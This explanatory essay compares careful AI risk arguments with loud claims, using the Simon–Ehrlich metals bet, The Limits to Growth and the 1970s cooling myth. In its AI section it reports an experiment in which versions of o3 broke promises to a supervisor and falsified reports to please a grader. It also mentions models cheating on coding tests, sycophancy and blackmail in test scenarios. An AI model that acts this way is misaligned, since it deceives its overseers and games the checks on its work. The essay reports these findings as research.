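# How careful AI risk arguments get judged by the loudest claims made beside them

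## What separates a careful AI risk argument from the loud claims made beside it?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. This is difficult partly because, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, engineers build a language model by running an optimisation process over trillions of words, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can look at the finished numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. Much alignment research therefore consists of experiments in which researchers put a model in a situation where it could do the intended thing or something else, and record what it does.

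An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Most of the harm that people already attribute to AI, such as chatbots encouraging a user's delusions, is far less severe. People who call AI an existential risk are mostly thinking of future systems, above all superintelligence, which would outperform every human at almost every mental task. They fear that its builders would fail to control its goals. Alignment research overlaps with research on existential risk, but a researcher can study why a model cheats on coding tests without holding any view about extinction.

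A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Two people may also be estimating different things, since one may have the next ten years in mind and the other all of the future. People who give high figures are often called "doomers", which is usually a hostile label.

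Someone making a careful argument about AI risk states its evidence, scope and uncertainty, and the argument could be shown wrong. A loud claim is sweeping, confident and widely repeated, and it comes from someone audiences see as being on the same side as the person making the careful argument. Four real examples follow, ordered from narrow to sweeping.

### A ladder of claims

The narrowest claims about AI risk come from laboratory measurements. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model for what they call reward-seeking. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn from this to do the task as intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader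 rewards and supply that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act alike, so researchers cannot tell them apart by ordinary observation.

The team, drawn from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, got around this by changing what the model believed. They took a saved copy of o3 and trained it further on thousands of invented documents, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy received documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The quantity of interest is a difference between two rates:

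gap = (broken promises when the grader wants completion) − (broken promises when the grader wants honesty)

The gap grew from 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) for an early copy of o3 to 78 points (87% − 9%) for a copy saved late in its reinforcement learning. It also widened in a second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used.

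The rise was measured in one training run of one model family, so finding no rise in other runs would cast doubt on the wider claim that reinforcement learning leads to reward-seeking. The measurement would also be worthless if it pointed to the grader for every model. To check, the team trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it leaned slightly towards the grader for the user-pleasing model, which the team attributes to that model's weak training rather than to the method. The team limits its claims to the tasks it tested, which were mostly short and simple.

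A hedged probability goes beyond anything that anyone has measured. One example comes from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and who puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long associated with pessimism about AI, sets out the calculation in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The blogger gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents at all, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they could then defeat humanity:

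0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

This estimate makes survival about 97% likely, so humanity's survival would not refute it. Evidence about the individual steps could still change it. If experiments raised the chance that ordinary training fails from 30% to 60%, the total would double to about 5%. The MIRI researcher also objects to the method, saying that multiplying enough middling guesses can make almost any event look improbable, and that the five steps leave out other routes to disaster, such as AI systems gradually outcompeting people. The blogger replies that he estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Other forecasters give a range. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared superhuman AI with precedents such as the impact of human intelligence and of corporations, and put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and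 1 in 6.

The third example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. It calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters polled that July agreed with it. Although its subject is extinction, the statement makes a modest claim. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign. An opponent could refute it by showing that the risk is negligible or that nothing useful can be done about it. An opponent could also argue that other problems deserve more attention,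 which no experiment would settle because it is partly a value judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make one of the more sweeping claims in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The claim is conditional and does not predict that someone will build such a system, which they want an international treaty to prevent. As Kraus summarises their reasoning, training for success produces systems that behave as if they want things, these wants will not match what the developers trained for, and a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity.

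Building a superintelligence and surviving would refute the book's thesis, but nobody could run that test safely if the thesis were true. Earlier evidence would have to address three questions that Kraus identifies as open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen in the years before superintelligence. Steady success at aligning increasingly strong models would seem to count against the book, but Yudkowsky and Soares discount it in advance, arguing that methods tested on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system strong enough to do so.

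Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the theory functionally unfalsifiable if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. The book's online appendix does offer evidence from current models, including cheating on coding tasks and blackmail in test scenarios. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks more like human vice than alien motives. Their charge seems partly right. The theory would be false under a certain condition, but its defenders accept very little that anyone could observe today as strong evidence against it.

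### What the narrower claims depend on

Even if the book's thesis is wrong, the more careful arguments can still hold. The late copy of o3 still broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other. The 2.6% estimate comes from a writer who rejects the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares but still urges readers to take jobs in alignment. The 2023 statement holds as long as the risk is large enough to deserve attention. Barnett and colleagues find the book's case meritless, but even they describe reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sycophancy as concerning. They regard risks with precedents of this kind as the most plausible.

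The importance of a laboratory finding can still depend on larger questions, even when its truth does not. If the thesis fails because humanity would defeat a hostile AI, the o3 result is unaffected. If it fails because training reliably produces the motives developers intend, the second factor in the 2.6% estimate should shrink as well, and the o3 result would look like a temporary defect of one training method. Højmark and colleagues themselves justify their work partly by what reward-seeking might do when nobody is supervising the model.

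### Two judgements from one researcher

The same person can make both careful and loud claims. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered a resignation post by his colleague Jacob Coxon. According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". In the same exchange he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", citing Anthropic's latest Risk Report.

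Hubinger's two judgements are compatible because they concern different systems. He judged the risk to be low for existing models, which people can test. His larger figure is about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He also supported the low-risk judgement better, citing a published assessment, though it came from the company that sells the models. GDN Online noted that he gave the larger figure without spelling out how AI would cause extinction.

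Fox LA put the figure above 10% in its headline and the judgement about present models further down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described such odds as an esoteric debate that had suddenly become a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. "Loud" here means that a claim spreads in this way. Such a claim may be right, or it may fail, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecasts of mass famine did. Some people choose to be loud because they think caution would mislead. Yudkowsky accepted that his book's bluntness might put some readers off, but told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening".

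### Straw men and weak men

When claims differ this much, a critic can choose which one to answer, and can choose badly. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished two forms of the straw man fallacy in 2006, and Aikin later developed the account with John Casey. In the textbook form, a critic distorts what an opponent said and then refutes the distortion. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, imagine two philosophers discussing the job interviews at their profession's conference. One mentions a proposal to amend the system because it is costly and stressful. The other rejects the proposal on the ground that abandoning the system would be a mistake, though nobody had proposed abandoning it.

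In a weak man argument, the critic picks the weakest argument that the other side really makes, defeats it without distorting it, and draws a conclusion about the whole case or the people behind it. Scott Alexander's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) emphasizes untypical people more than weak arguments. In his example, an atheist rejects religion because of the Westboro Baptist Church, which is notorious for disrupting soldiers' funerals. The church exists and does what the atheist describes, but its conduct isn't evidence of what an ordinary parish believes.

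It is easy to criticize the o3 experiment without addressing its result. A critic who objects that Højmark and colleagues think o3 wants to kill everyone is attacking a straw man, because they don't claim that. Another critic might point out that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, argue that nobody could know such a thing, and conclude that alignment research is not serious. Yudkowsky's remark is real, but it has no bearing on the 78-point gap in the experiment.

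Alexander suggests two reasons why weak men persuade. People think of a group through its central examples, and repeated attacks on an extreme member can make that member seem central. People who have watched a bad argument lose may also doubt a better one later. He illustrates both ideas but doesn't measure either effect. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which considers an AI takeover plausible, raises a similar worry that MIRI's overconfidence has already made the issue less credible.

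Aikin and Casey argue that criticising a weak argument is a fallacy only when the critic uses the easy victory to close a discussion early or to dismiss the other side as incompetent. By that test, a critic may attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as hard as the evidence allows, provided the verdict is applied only to the book. Whether Yudkowsky and Soares are unrepresentative is also disputable. The researchers' median of 5% suggests that they are, at least in their confidence. But Barnett and colleagues chose the book because they see Yudkowsky as the central figure of the AI safety community and could find no text closer to a canonical statement of its case.

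## What was the Simon–Ehrlich bet, and what did it test?

In September 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether five metals would cost more ten years later. Ehrlich, who had forecast mass famine, expected scarcity to push the prices up. Simon expected them to fall, and he won. Many people have since treated his win as a verdict on environmental warnings in general, although the bet concerned only metal prices.

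### What Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich taught at Stanford and specialised in butterflies. In 1964 he and the botanist Peter Raven popularised the idea of coevolution, in which species such as plants and the insects that eat them shape each other's evolution. He became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne, though the publisher put only his name on it. The book sold three million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* more than twenty times.

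The Ehrlichs argued that the world was adding people faster than it could grow food for them. The first edition of their book opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." They wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". They also thought India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. In 1970 Paul Ehrlich warned that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years, and in a 1971 speech he said he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000".

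Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, credits Ehrlich for being so specific. Anyone could check these forecasts, and they failed. New crop varieties and farming methods, together called the Green Revolution, raised food production faster than population grew. India's population doubled over the following decades, and its people ate more calories per head.

People whose warnings do not come true can sometimes reply that the warnings made others act in time. The Ehrlichs could not say this, because they had written that no programme could prevent the deaths. Many experts of the period also thought population growth was a grave threat, but few of them predicted dates and death tolls on television.

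### Simon's theory and his challenge

Simon believed that population growth would make resources cheaper in the long run. Suppose a growing population needs more copper than the mines can supply. The price rises, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, use less copper, or find a substitute. Some of them succeed, and their discoveries remain in use after the shortage has passed, so copper ends up cheaper than it was before. A larger population also contains more people who might make such discoveries. According to Econlib (2009), an economics website, Simon liked to quote the 19th-century economist Henry George, who observed that hawks and people both eat chickens, but that chickens become scarcer when there are more hawks and more plentiful when there are more people.

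Some historical evidence supported Simon. In 1963 the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had shown that the cost of producing a unit of minerals fell "rapidly and persistently" between 1890 and 1957. But Simon's theory requires prices to rise for a time, because the rise prompts people to search, and it doesn't specify how long the search will take.

Simon was much less famous than Ehrlich, and a report carried by the public radio station WFDD suggests that this was why he proposed the bet. He made the challenge during an exchange with Ehrlich in *Social Science Quarterly*. Simon offered to take Ehrlich's bet on England or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 on his belief that the cost of raw materials "will not rise in the long run". His opponent could choose any materials whose prices governments didn't control, and any date more than a year away.

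Ehrlich consulted two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, and they chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. *The Special Case of Paul Ehrlich* (Bradley, 2021) reprints Simon's account, in which the three said they would "accept Simon's astonishing offer before other greedy people jump in."

### From $1,000 to $576.07

On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980, which made a basket worth $1,000. On 29 September 1990 the two sides would value the same quantities of metal and adjust for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the basket was worth more than $1,000, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the basket was worth less.

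US consumer prices rose by a factor of about 1.58 over the decade, so the value of each metal in 1980 dollars was:

$200 × (1990 price ÷ 1980 price) ÷ 1.58

Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88, which turned $200 into about $56. Chromium slipped only from $3.90 to $3.70, but after inflation its $200 had become about $120. Copper, nickel and tungsten made up the rest of a basket that was now worth $423.93:

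$1,000 − $423.93 = $576.07

Adjusted for inflation, the price of the basket had fallen by about 58%. Even without that adjustment, the metals were worth about $670, a third less than Ehrlich's group had notionally paid for them. Meanwhile the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, the largest increase in any decade up to then. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07 in the mail. Kestenbaum (2014) reported for NPR that it came without a note.

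Simon took the riskier side. A price cannot fall below zero, so Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), compare his position to a short sale, in which an investor sells an asset they do not own and profits if its price drops. They argue that he should have asked for as many different resources as possible, because a few metals can easily rise together by chance. Ehrlich would also have lost money on a broader basket in the 1980s, so his choice of metals does not explain the result.

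### One decade out of a century

The choice of decade mattered more. All five metals were unusually expensive in 1980, according to Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication who spent his youth in the environmental movement. Explaining why their prices fell from that peak does not require a theory about human ingenuity.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, asked who would have won if the two men had started in a different year. They took US Geological Survey prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008, imagined spending an equal sum on each metal in every possible starting year, and followed the basket for ten years. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 resulting bets and Simon 38. The average bet would have earned Ehrlich 12.8%. Over 25 years, he would have won 59.5% of 84 bets. The decade the two men actually used was among the 15 worst for the buyer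 of the metals.

Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky. The economist Philip Lawn agreed in a published comment, describing both men as unskilled in its title. He added that the outcome did not show that growth has no environmental limits.

These figures are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look. The 99 bets overlap heavily, since a bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so a single boom can produce a long run of wins. When two earlier researchers split the 20th century into ten decades, they found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, and would also have won a bet on the whole century. The average return is also misleading, because it can favor Ehrlich even if metals become no more expensive in the long run. If a metal doubles in price over one decade and halves over the next, it ends where it started,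 but the two bets return +100% and −50%, an average of +25%.

The end date also affects the answer. Kiel and colleagues stopped in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices, and 1998 to 2008 was the best decade for Ehrlich in their data. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the original bet had run until 2011. In reply to such arguments, the economist Mark Perry called Simon "more right than lucky" and cited a broader commodity index whose real value fell between 1934 and 2013.

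Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, objected to using prices to measure scarcity. She argued that governments, cartels and speculators all move commodity prices, and that physical scarcity hardly affects them until a resource is almost exhausted. If she was right, a long decline in prices would not prove Simon's case either. Her objection weakens the bet as a test, but it also makes the scarcity theory harder to test, because it leaves no obvious early sign that a resource is running out.

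Our World in Data, a research publication, points out that both men held views about the long run, which ten years of mineral prices do not capture. Some invented numbers show how little one decade can settle. Suppose that real prices fall in 60% of decades if Simon is right about the long run and in 40% if Ehrlich is right. Someone who began undecided should then be only 60% confident that Simon is right after seeing him win. The size of the fall is some further evidence for Simon, because a 58% drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that shortages were already close in 1980, and Ehrlich's group had picked these metals because they expected large increases.

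### The second offer

Simon offered Ehrlich a rematch, raising the stake to $20,000 and letting him choose any resources and any period, but Ehrlich declined. Then, on 12 May 1995, Simon published a challenge in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that he invited environmentalists to bet that "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse. In *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, Collins quotes a still broader claim, which the *Chronicle* attributed to Simon that year, that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" in the United States and the world had improved.

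Within days Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends between 1994 and 2004, listed in Econlib (2008). They predicted a warmer climate, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air, more ozone near the ground, and higher sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia. They expected less fertile cropland, farm soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish per person, and less firewood per person in poor countries. They also expected less virgin tropical forest, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap between the world's richest and poorest tenths.

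Simon refused the offer. He said it was as if he had predicted better athletic performances at the Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the weather or the condition of the track. He would have accepted a bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food prices and calories per person.

Simon would have lost heavily on the 15 trends. In *Care to Wager Again*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) gave 11 to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon, with three too uncertain to call. If those three had paid nothing, Simon would have owed a net $10,000. When they used the latest data instead of stopping in 2004, they still gave Ehrlich and Schneider nine and Simon three. Their count against Simon is easier to trust because they are sympathetic to him and conclude that later events largely vindicated his optimism.

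Simon's refusal is easier to defend for some trends than for others. A bet can test a disagreement only if the two sides expect different outcomes, and Simon's own theory predicted several of the listed trends. He expected farmers to need less land per person as yields rose, and people stop burning firewood as they grow richer. Rice and wheat are similar. An Econlib reader calculated from UN and US census figures that annual production per person fell between 1992–94 and 2002–04, from 96.5 to 93.2 kg for rice and from 100.1 to 93.6 kg for wheat. But the total calories supplied per person rose over the same period because people ate more of other foods.

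Simon would mostly have won on the measures he preferred. *Truth Serum*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, quotes figures from Desrochers and colleagues showing that average life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and that fish consumption per person rose by 7% once fish farming is counted. Of the measures Simon named, only deaths from skin cancer went against him.

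The defence works less well for temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon had claimed that every measure of environmental welfare was improving, and a warming climate is reasonable evidence against that claim. In an essay for AIER, a free-market institute, Geloso answers that Simon expected markets to solve such problems only where governments let them, and that many governments subsidise fuel. Simon did often state this condition. But if his defenders can blame governments for every trend that goes wrong, his optimism becomes almost as hard to refute as a prediction of disaster that gives no date.

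Caplan noticed how moderate Ehrlich became when money was at stake. Ehrlich offered "15 mild-mannered claims" in place of his earlier predictions of famines and vanished nations. Most of these claims extended trends that scientists had already measured, and most came true.

Simon made another bet in 1996, wagering $1,000 with David South, a professor of forestry at Auburn University, that the real price of timber would fall over the next five years. He paid after one year because he expected prices to stay above their 1996 level, and they did. Like his win on the metals, this loss is weak evidence about his theory.

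### What the bet came to stand for

The bet did not test Ehrlich's best-known forecasts, which were about famine. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and that decade had ended without such famines before the bet began. Even if all five metals had tripled in price by 1990, those forecasts would still have been wrong.

Ehrlich made a version of this argument himself after losing. Metal prices, he told a reporter, "really don't have much to do with environmental quality". He also said that Simon had goaded him into a bet on something of marginal importance. In another passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted, he and his wife called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". Ehrlich was right that metal prices are a poor measure of the state of the air or the forests. But Simon could point out that Ehrlich had accepted the bet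 eagerly in 1980 and had forecast many shortages of natural resources in print. The metals, which Ehrlich had chosen himself, were a fair test of that part of his thinking.

Simon's admirers made the opposite mistake and applied the result to questions that nobody had bet on. In February 1997, Ed Regis profiled Simon as "The Doomslayer" in the magazine *WIRED*. Regis listed common worries about resources, dirty air and water, and dying species, and declared them all false. Desrochers (2015), *The Simon-Ehrlich wager 25 years on*, appeared under the claim that the bet had shown "Malthusians are always wrong". (Malthusians, after the economist Thomas Malthus, think that population tends to outgrow its resources.) Kiel and colleagues found the story of the bet in most environmental economics textbooks and in many opinion articles against environmental regulation.

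This reading is most mistaken about pollution. American air and water did become cleaner in the 1980s and 1990s, but Karpf points out that Congress had passed strict laws against polluting them in the early 1970s, so the improvement may show that the laws worked. Karpf is unsure whether the laws would have passed without alarming rhetoric like Ehrlich's. Like the historian Paul Sabin in his book on the bet, he also thinks the rhetoric later somewhat reduced public trust in environmental scientists. Geloso, who admires Simon, agrees that conservatives have used the bet as a "bludgeon" and that it "says much less" than they suppose. He thinks it refuted the claim that the world was about to run out of resources but did not settle the question of pollution.

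Sabin also told Kestenbaum he worried that the bet may have helped leave environmental debate to two extremes, one certain of catastrophe and the other certain that all would be well.

### The quarrel over Ehrlich's obituary

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. An early obituary, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026), noted that people often called him alarmist and that he believed scientists had a duty to speak out. Another, *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026), ranked him among the most influential scientists of the 20th century but said that his overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies.

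On 18 November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), one of the most prestigious scientific journals, published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". According to Demsas, it dealt mainly with his work on butterflies and gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, which put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Critics with very different politics objected. Bolt's *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026) appeared on the conservative site Townhall on 1 December. Rotter's *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human* (2026) followed a day later on Watts Up With That, a site that disputes mainstream climate science. Demsas's article appeared on 3 December in *The Argument*, a liberal magazine.

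Demsas made the most detailed case, arguing that a scientific journal that honours a researcher should say how the predictions turned out. Her example was Stephen Hawking, whose 1971 prediction about merging black holes was confirmed by physicists in 2025. She also objected that the tribute left out forced sterilisation. Ehrlich had wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men with several children, and to help by sending helicopters and surgical instruments. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people, and in some places people had to have the operation to get a ration card. India had run its own population programme since the 1950s, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to Ehrlich, but he had publicly argued for coercion.

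The headline on Rotter's article, that Ehrlich was wrong about everything, goes too far. Biologists still use the idea of coevolution, and he and Schneider were right about most of the trends they offered to bet on in 1995. Rotter's main complaint was that in 25 years Ehrlich had never said "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong." He had come closest in 2004, when he admitted that some of his forecasts had not come true but said he felt "little embarrassment". In 2015 he said that if he were writing the book again, his language would be "even more apocalyptic".

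## What did failed predictions do to careful environmental research?

Ehrlich's famine forecasts deservedly damaged his reputation. It is harder to establish whether they, or other dramatic forecasts, also damaged the reputations of researchers who had claimed much less. Part of the American public lost trust in environmental science between the 1970s and the 2010s, after several famous forecasts had failed. But many other things happened in those decades, and few people measured how any single forecast affected trust.

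### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described a computer model of the world that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, officials and industrialists. The model covers the years 1900 to 2100 and tracks population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources, each of which affects the others. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how people live, industry grows until extracting scarce resources takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out machinery. Industry then collapses, and food production and population fall, all before 2100. In more hopeful runs, people act early and growth levels off gently.

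*The Limits to Growth* said its graphs were "not exact predictions" for any particular year. It compared what the model could show to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will slow, turn and fall, without knowing how high it will go.

The dates that critics later quoted came from a separate and much simpler calculation. It begins with *s*, the number of years that known reserves of a resource would last if people went on using it at the same rate. If use grows by a constant proportion *r* each year, the reserves run out sooner:

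years = ln(*r* × *s* + 1) ÷ *r*

Meadows and her co-authors wanted to show how quickly steady growth uses up even a very large stock. They calculated that reserves of chromium, one of the metals in the Simon–Ehrlich bet, would last 420 years if use stayed constant, but only about 95 years if it grew by 2.6% a year. With the same growth, five times the reserves would last 154 years. For copper they got 21 years, or 48 with five times the reserves.

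According to *Cassandra's curse* (Bardi, 2011), the *Forbes* science editor Ronald Bailey claimed in 1989 that *The Limits to Growth* had set dates for the exhaustion of each resource. Gold was supposed to run out by 1981, mercury and tin later in the 1980s, zinc and oil in the early 1990s, and copper, lead and natural gas by 1993, 21 years after the book's publication in 1972. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins soon made a similar claim in an academic journal. In 1992 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the book had predicted that modern society would perish by the 1980s. The Tyee (2008) pointed out that a newspaper columnist was still repeating the legend about the metals. Resilience, a website on environmental limits, traces a second legend, that the Club of Rome had disavowed the book, to Julian Simon's 1981 book *The Ultimate Resource*.

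Donella Meadows replied in a 1995 column that the book contained only "if, then" statements, and that nobody ever criticised its optimistic scenarios as too cheery. She had once asked the journalist Gregg Easterbrook how to stop the rumour. He told her that journalists look up earlier articles in a database, so every repetition makes the rumour stronger. Easterbrook later repeated the rumour in his own book.

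The team had made the misreading easier. They wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth", and explained only in the next paragraph that real supplies would also depend on costs, technology and substitutes. Elsewhere they wrote that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which is a conditional claim but not a cautious one. Brian Hayes, who rewrote the model line by line for American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), counted more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them highly uncertain, and found no statistical analysis of the errors. He judged the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". In this case the same team made both the careful argument and the loud claim, sometimes on neighbouring pages.

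Economists rejected *The Limits to Growth* before any predicted date had passed, so failed predictions cannot explain why they did. Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) called it "less than pseudoscience" in a *New York Times* review. They pointed out that demand in the model grows exponentially, while technology can at most double reserves and crop yields and cut pollution by three quarters, so a collapse is built in. The model also had no prices, which in reality would push people to save scarce materials. Within a week of publication, the Yale economist Henry Wallich called the book "a piece of irresponsible nonsense" in *Newsweek*. *Foreign Affairs* reviewed it under a title about a computer that printed out "wolf", according to The Nation's *'The Limits to Growth'*. The popular book came out two years before the team's full technical report, and Walter Hecox argued in 1976 that this order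 weakened the work's scientific impact.

The false dates may have done more harm among general readers. Bardi, who defends the book, places the turning point in the late 1980s, when Bailey's article appeared. But oil had also become cheap by then, which would have made warnings about scarcity look foolish even to people who had read the book correctly. Nobody surveyed readers before and after, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Bardi also wonders whether industry organised the ridicule, but admits he has no evidence.

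The long-run scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* have not failed. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) fitted the model to newer data and still got a collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later than in the standard run. *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four scenarios with recent data. The two that fitted best both end in decline, but only one ends in collapse. The fit is weak evidence so far, because the scenarios begin to differ strongly only after 2020.

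### The ice age that few papers predicted

People who doubt global warming often say that climate scientists in the 1970s were just as sure that an ice age was approaching. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) checked this claim by searching the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 for papers about the climate of the coming decades or century. They sorted 71 papers by the direction of change each supported, and counted how often other scientists had cited them.

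| Direction | Papers | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |
| Neutral or undecided | 20 | 424 |
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |

Some of the papers counted as warming papers only estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, without forecasting warming. They were included because scientists already agreed that carbon dioxide was increasing. Even so, a consensus on cooling would have produced many cooling papers and hardly any warming ones. A 1977 survey of 24 leading climatologists also found that they leaned towards slight warming.

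The worry about cooling had a basis. Weather stations had recorded a fall in average temperature since the 1940s, mainly in the northern hemisphere, and scientists knew that dust and smoke in the air can block sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who joined Ehrlich's 1995 offer to Simon, calculated that quadrupling this pollution might trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws, and by 1975 Schneider had co-written a paper showing that the first had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

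Journalists made global cooling sound more certain than it was, especially after some severe winters. *Newsweek*'s article "The Cooling World" (1975) named four scientists, none of whom offered a forecast. That year the *New York Times* ran one headline suggesting major cooling might be ahead and another reporting a warming trend. The popular book *The Cooling* warned of billions of deaths by 2050, although the climatologist who wrote its preface said there were very few pages he could accept without question.

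The story became useful to politicians three decades later. In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a 1972 National Science Board report as saying that the present warm period should soon give way to the next glacial age. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, in which the board said that human activity had possibly, or even probably, already changed the path of the climate. Senator James Inhofe used the shortened quotation in the Senate. Peterson and colleagues show that opponents of climate policy repeatedly used the myth. They did not test whether it persuaded anyone, and some people who repeat it may already have disliked climate policy.

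### Schneider on honesty and effectiveness

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, Schneider described a "double ethical bind". As a scientist, he had to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat. But he also wanted to prevent harm, which required public support and therefore press coverage, so he had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about his doubts. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

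Simon quoted the remark in the American Physical Society's newsletter in 1996 without that last sentence, which made Schneider seem to recommend exaggeration. Schneider answered in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about short media interviews, and that Simon had also left out the phrase about the double bind. His solution was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write longer articles and books where anyone could look up the caveats.

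Simon's version comes close to a straw man, since the missing sentence changes the meaning. But even in the full quotation, Schneider admitted that scientists who talk to the press are tempted to leave out their doubts, and a reader could reasonably trust his interviews a little less. It would be a mistake to distrust his research too without evidence, particularly as he had helped to correct his own paper on cooling. Critics of climate science have quoted the shortened remark ever since, but its effect on public trust is unknown.

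### *The Skeptical Environmentalist*

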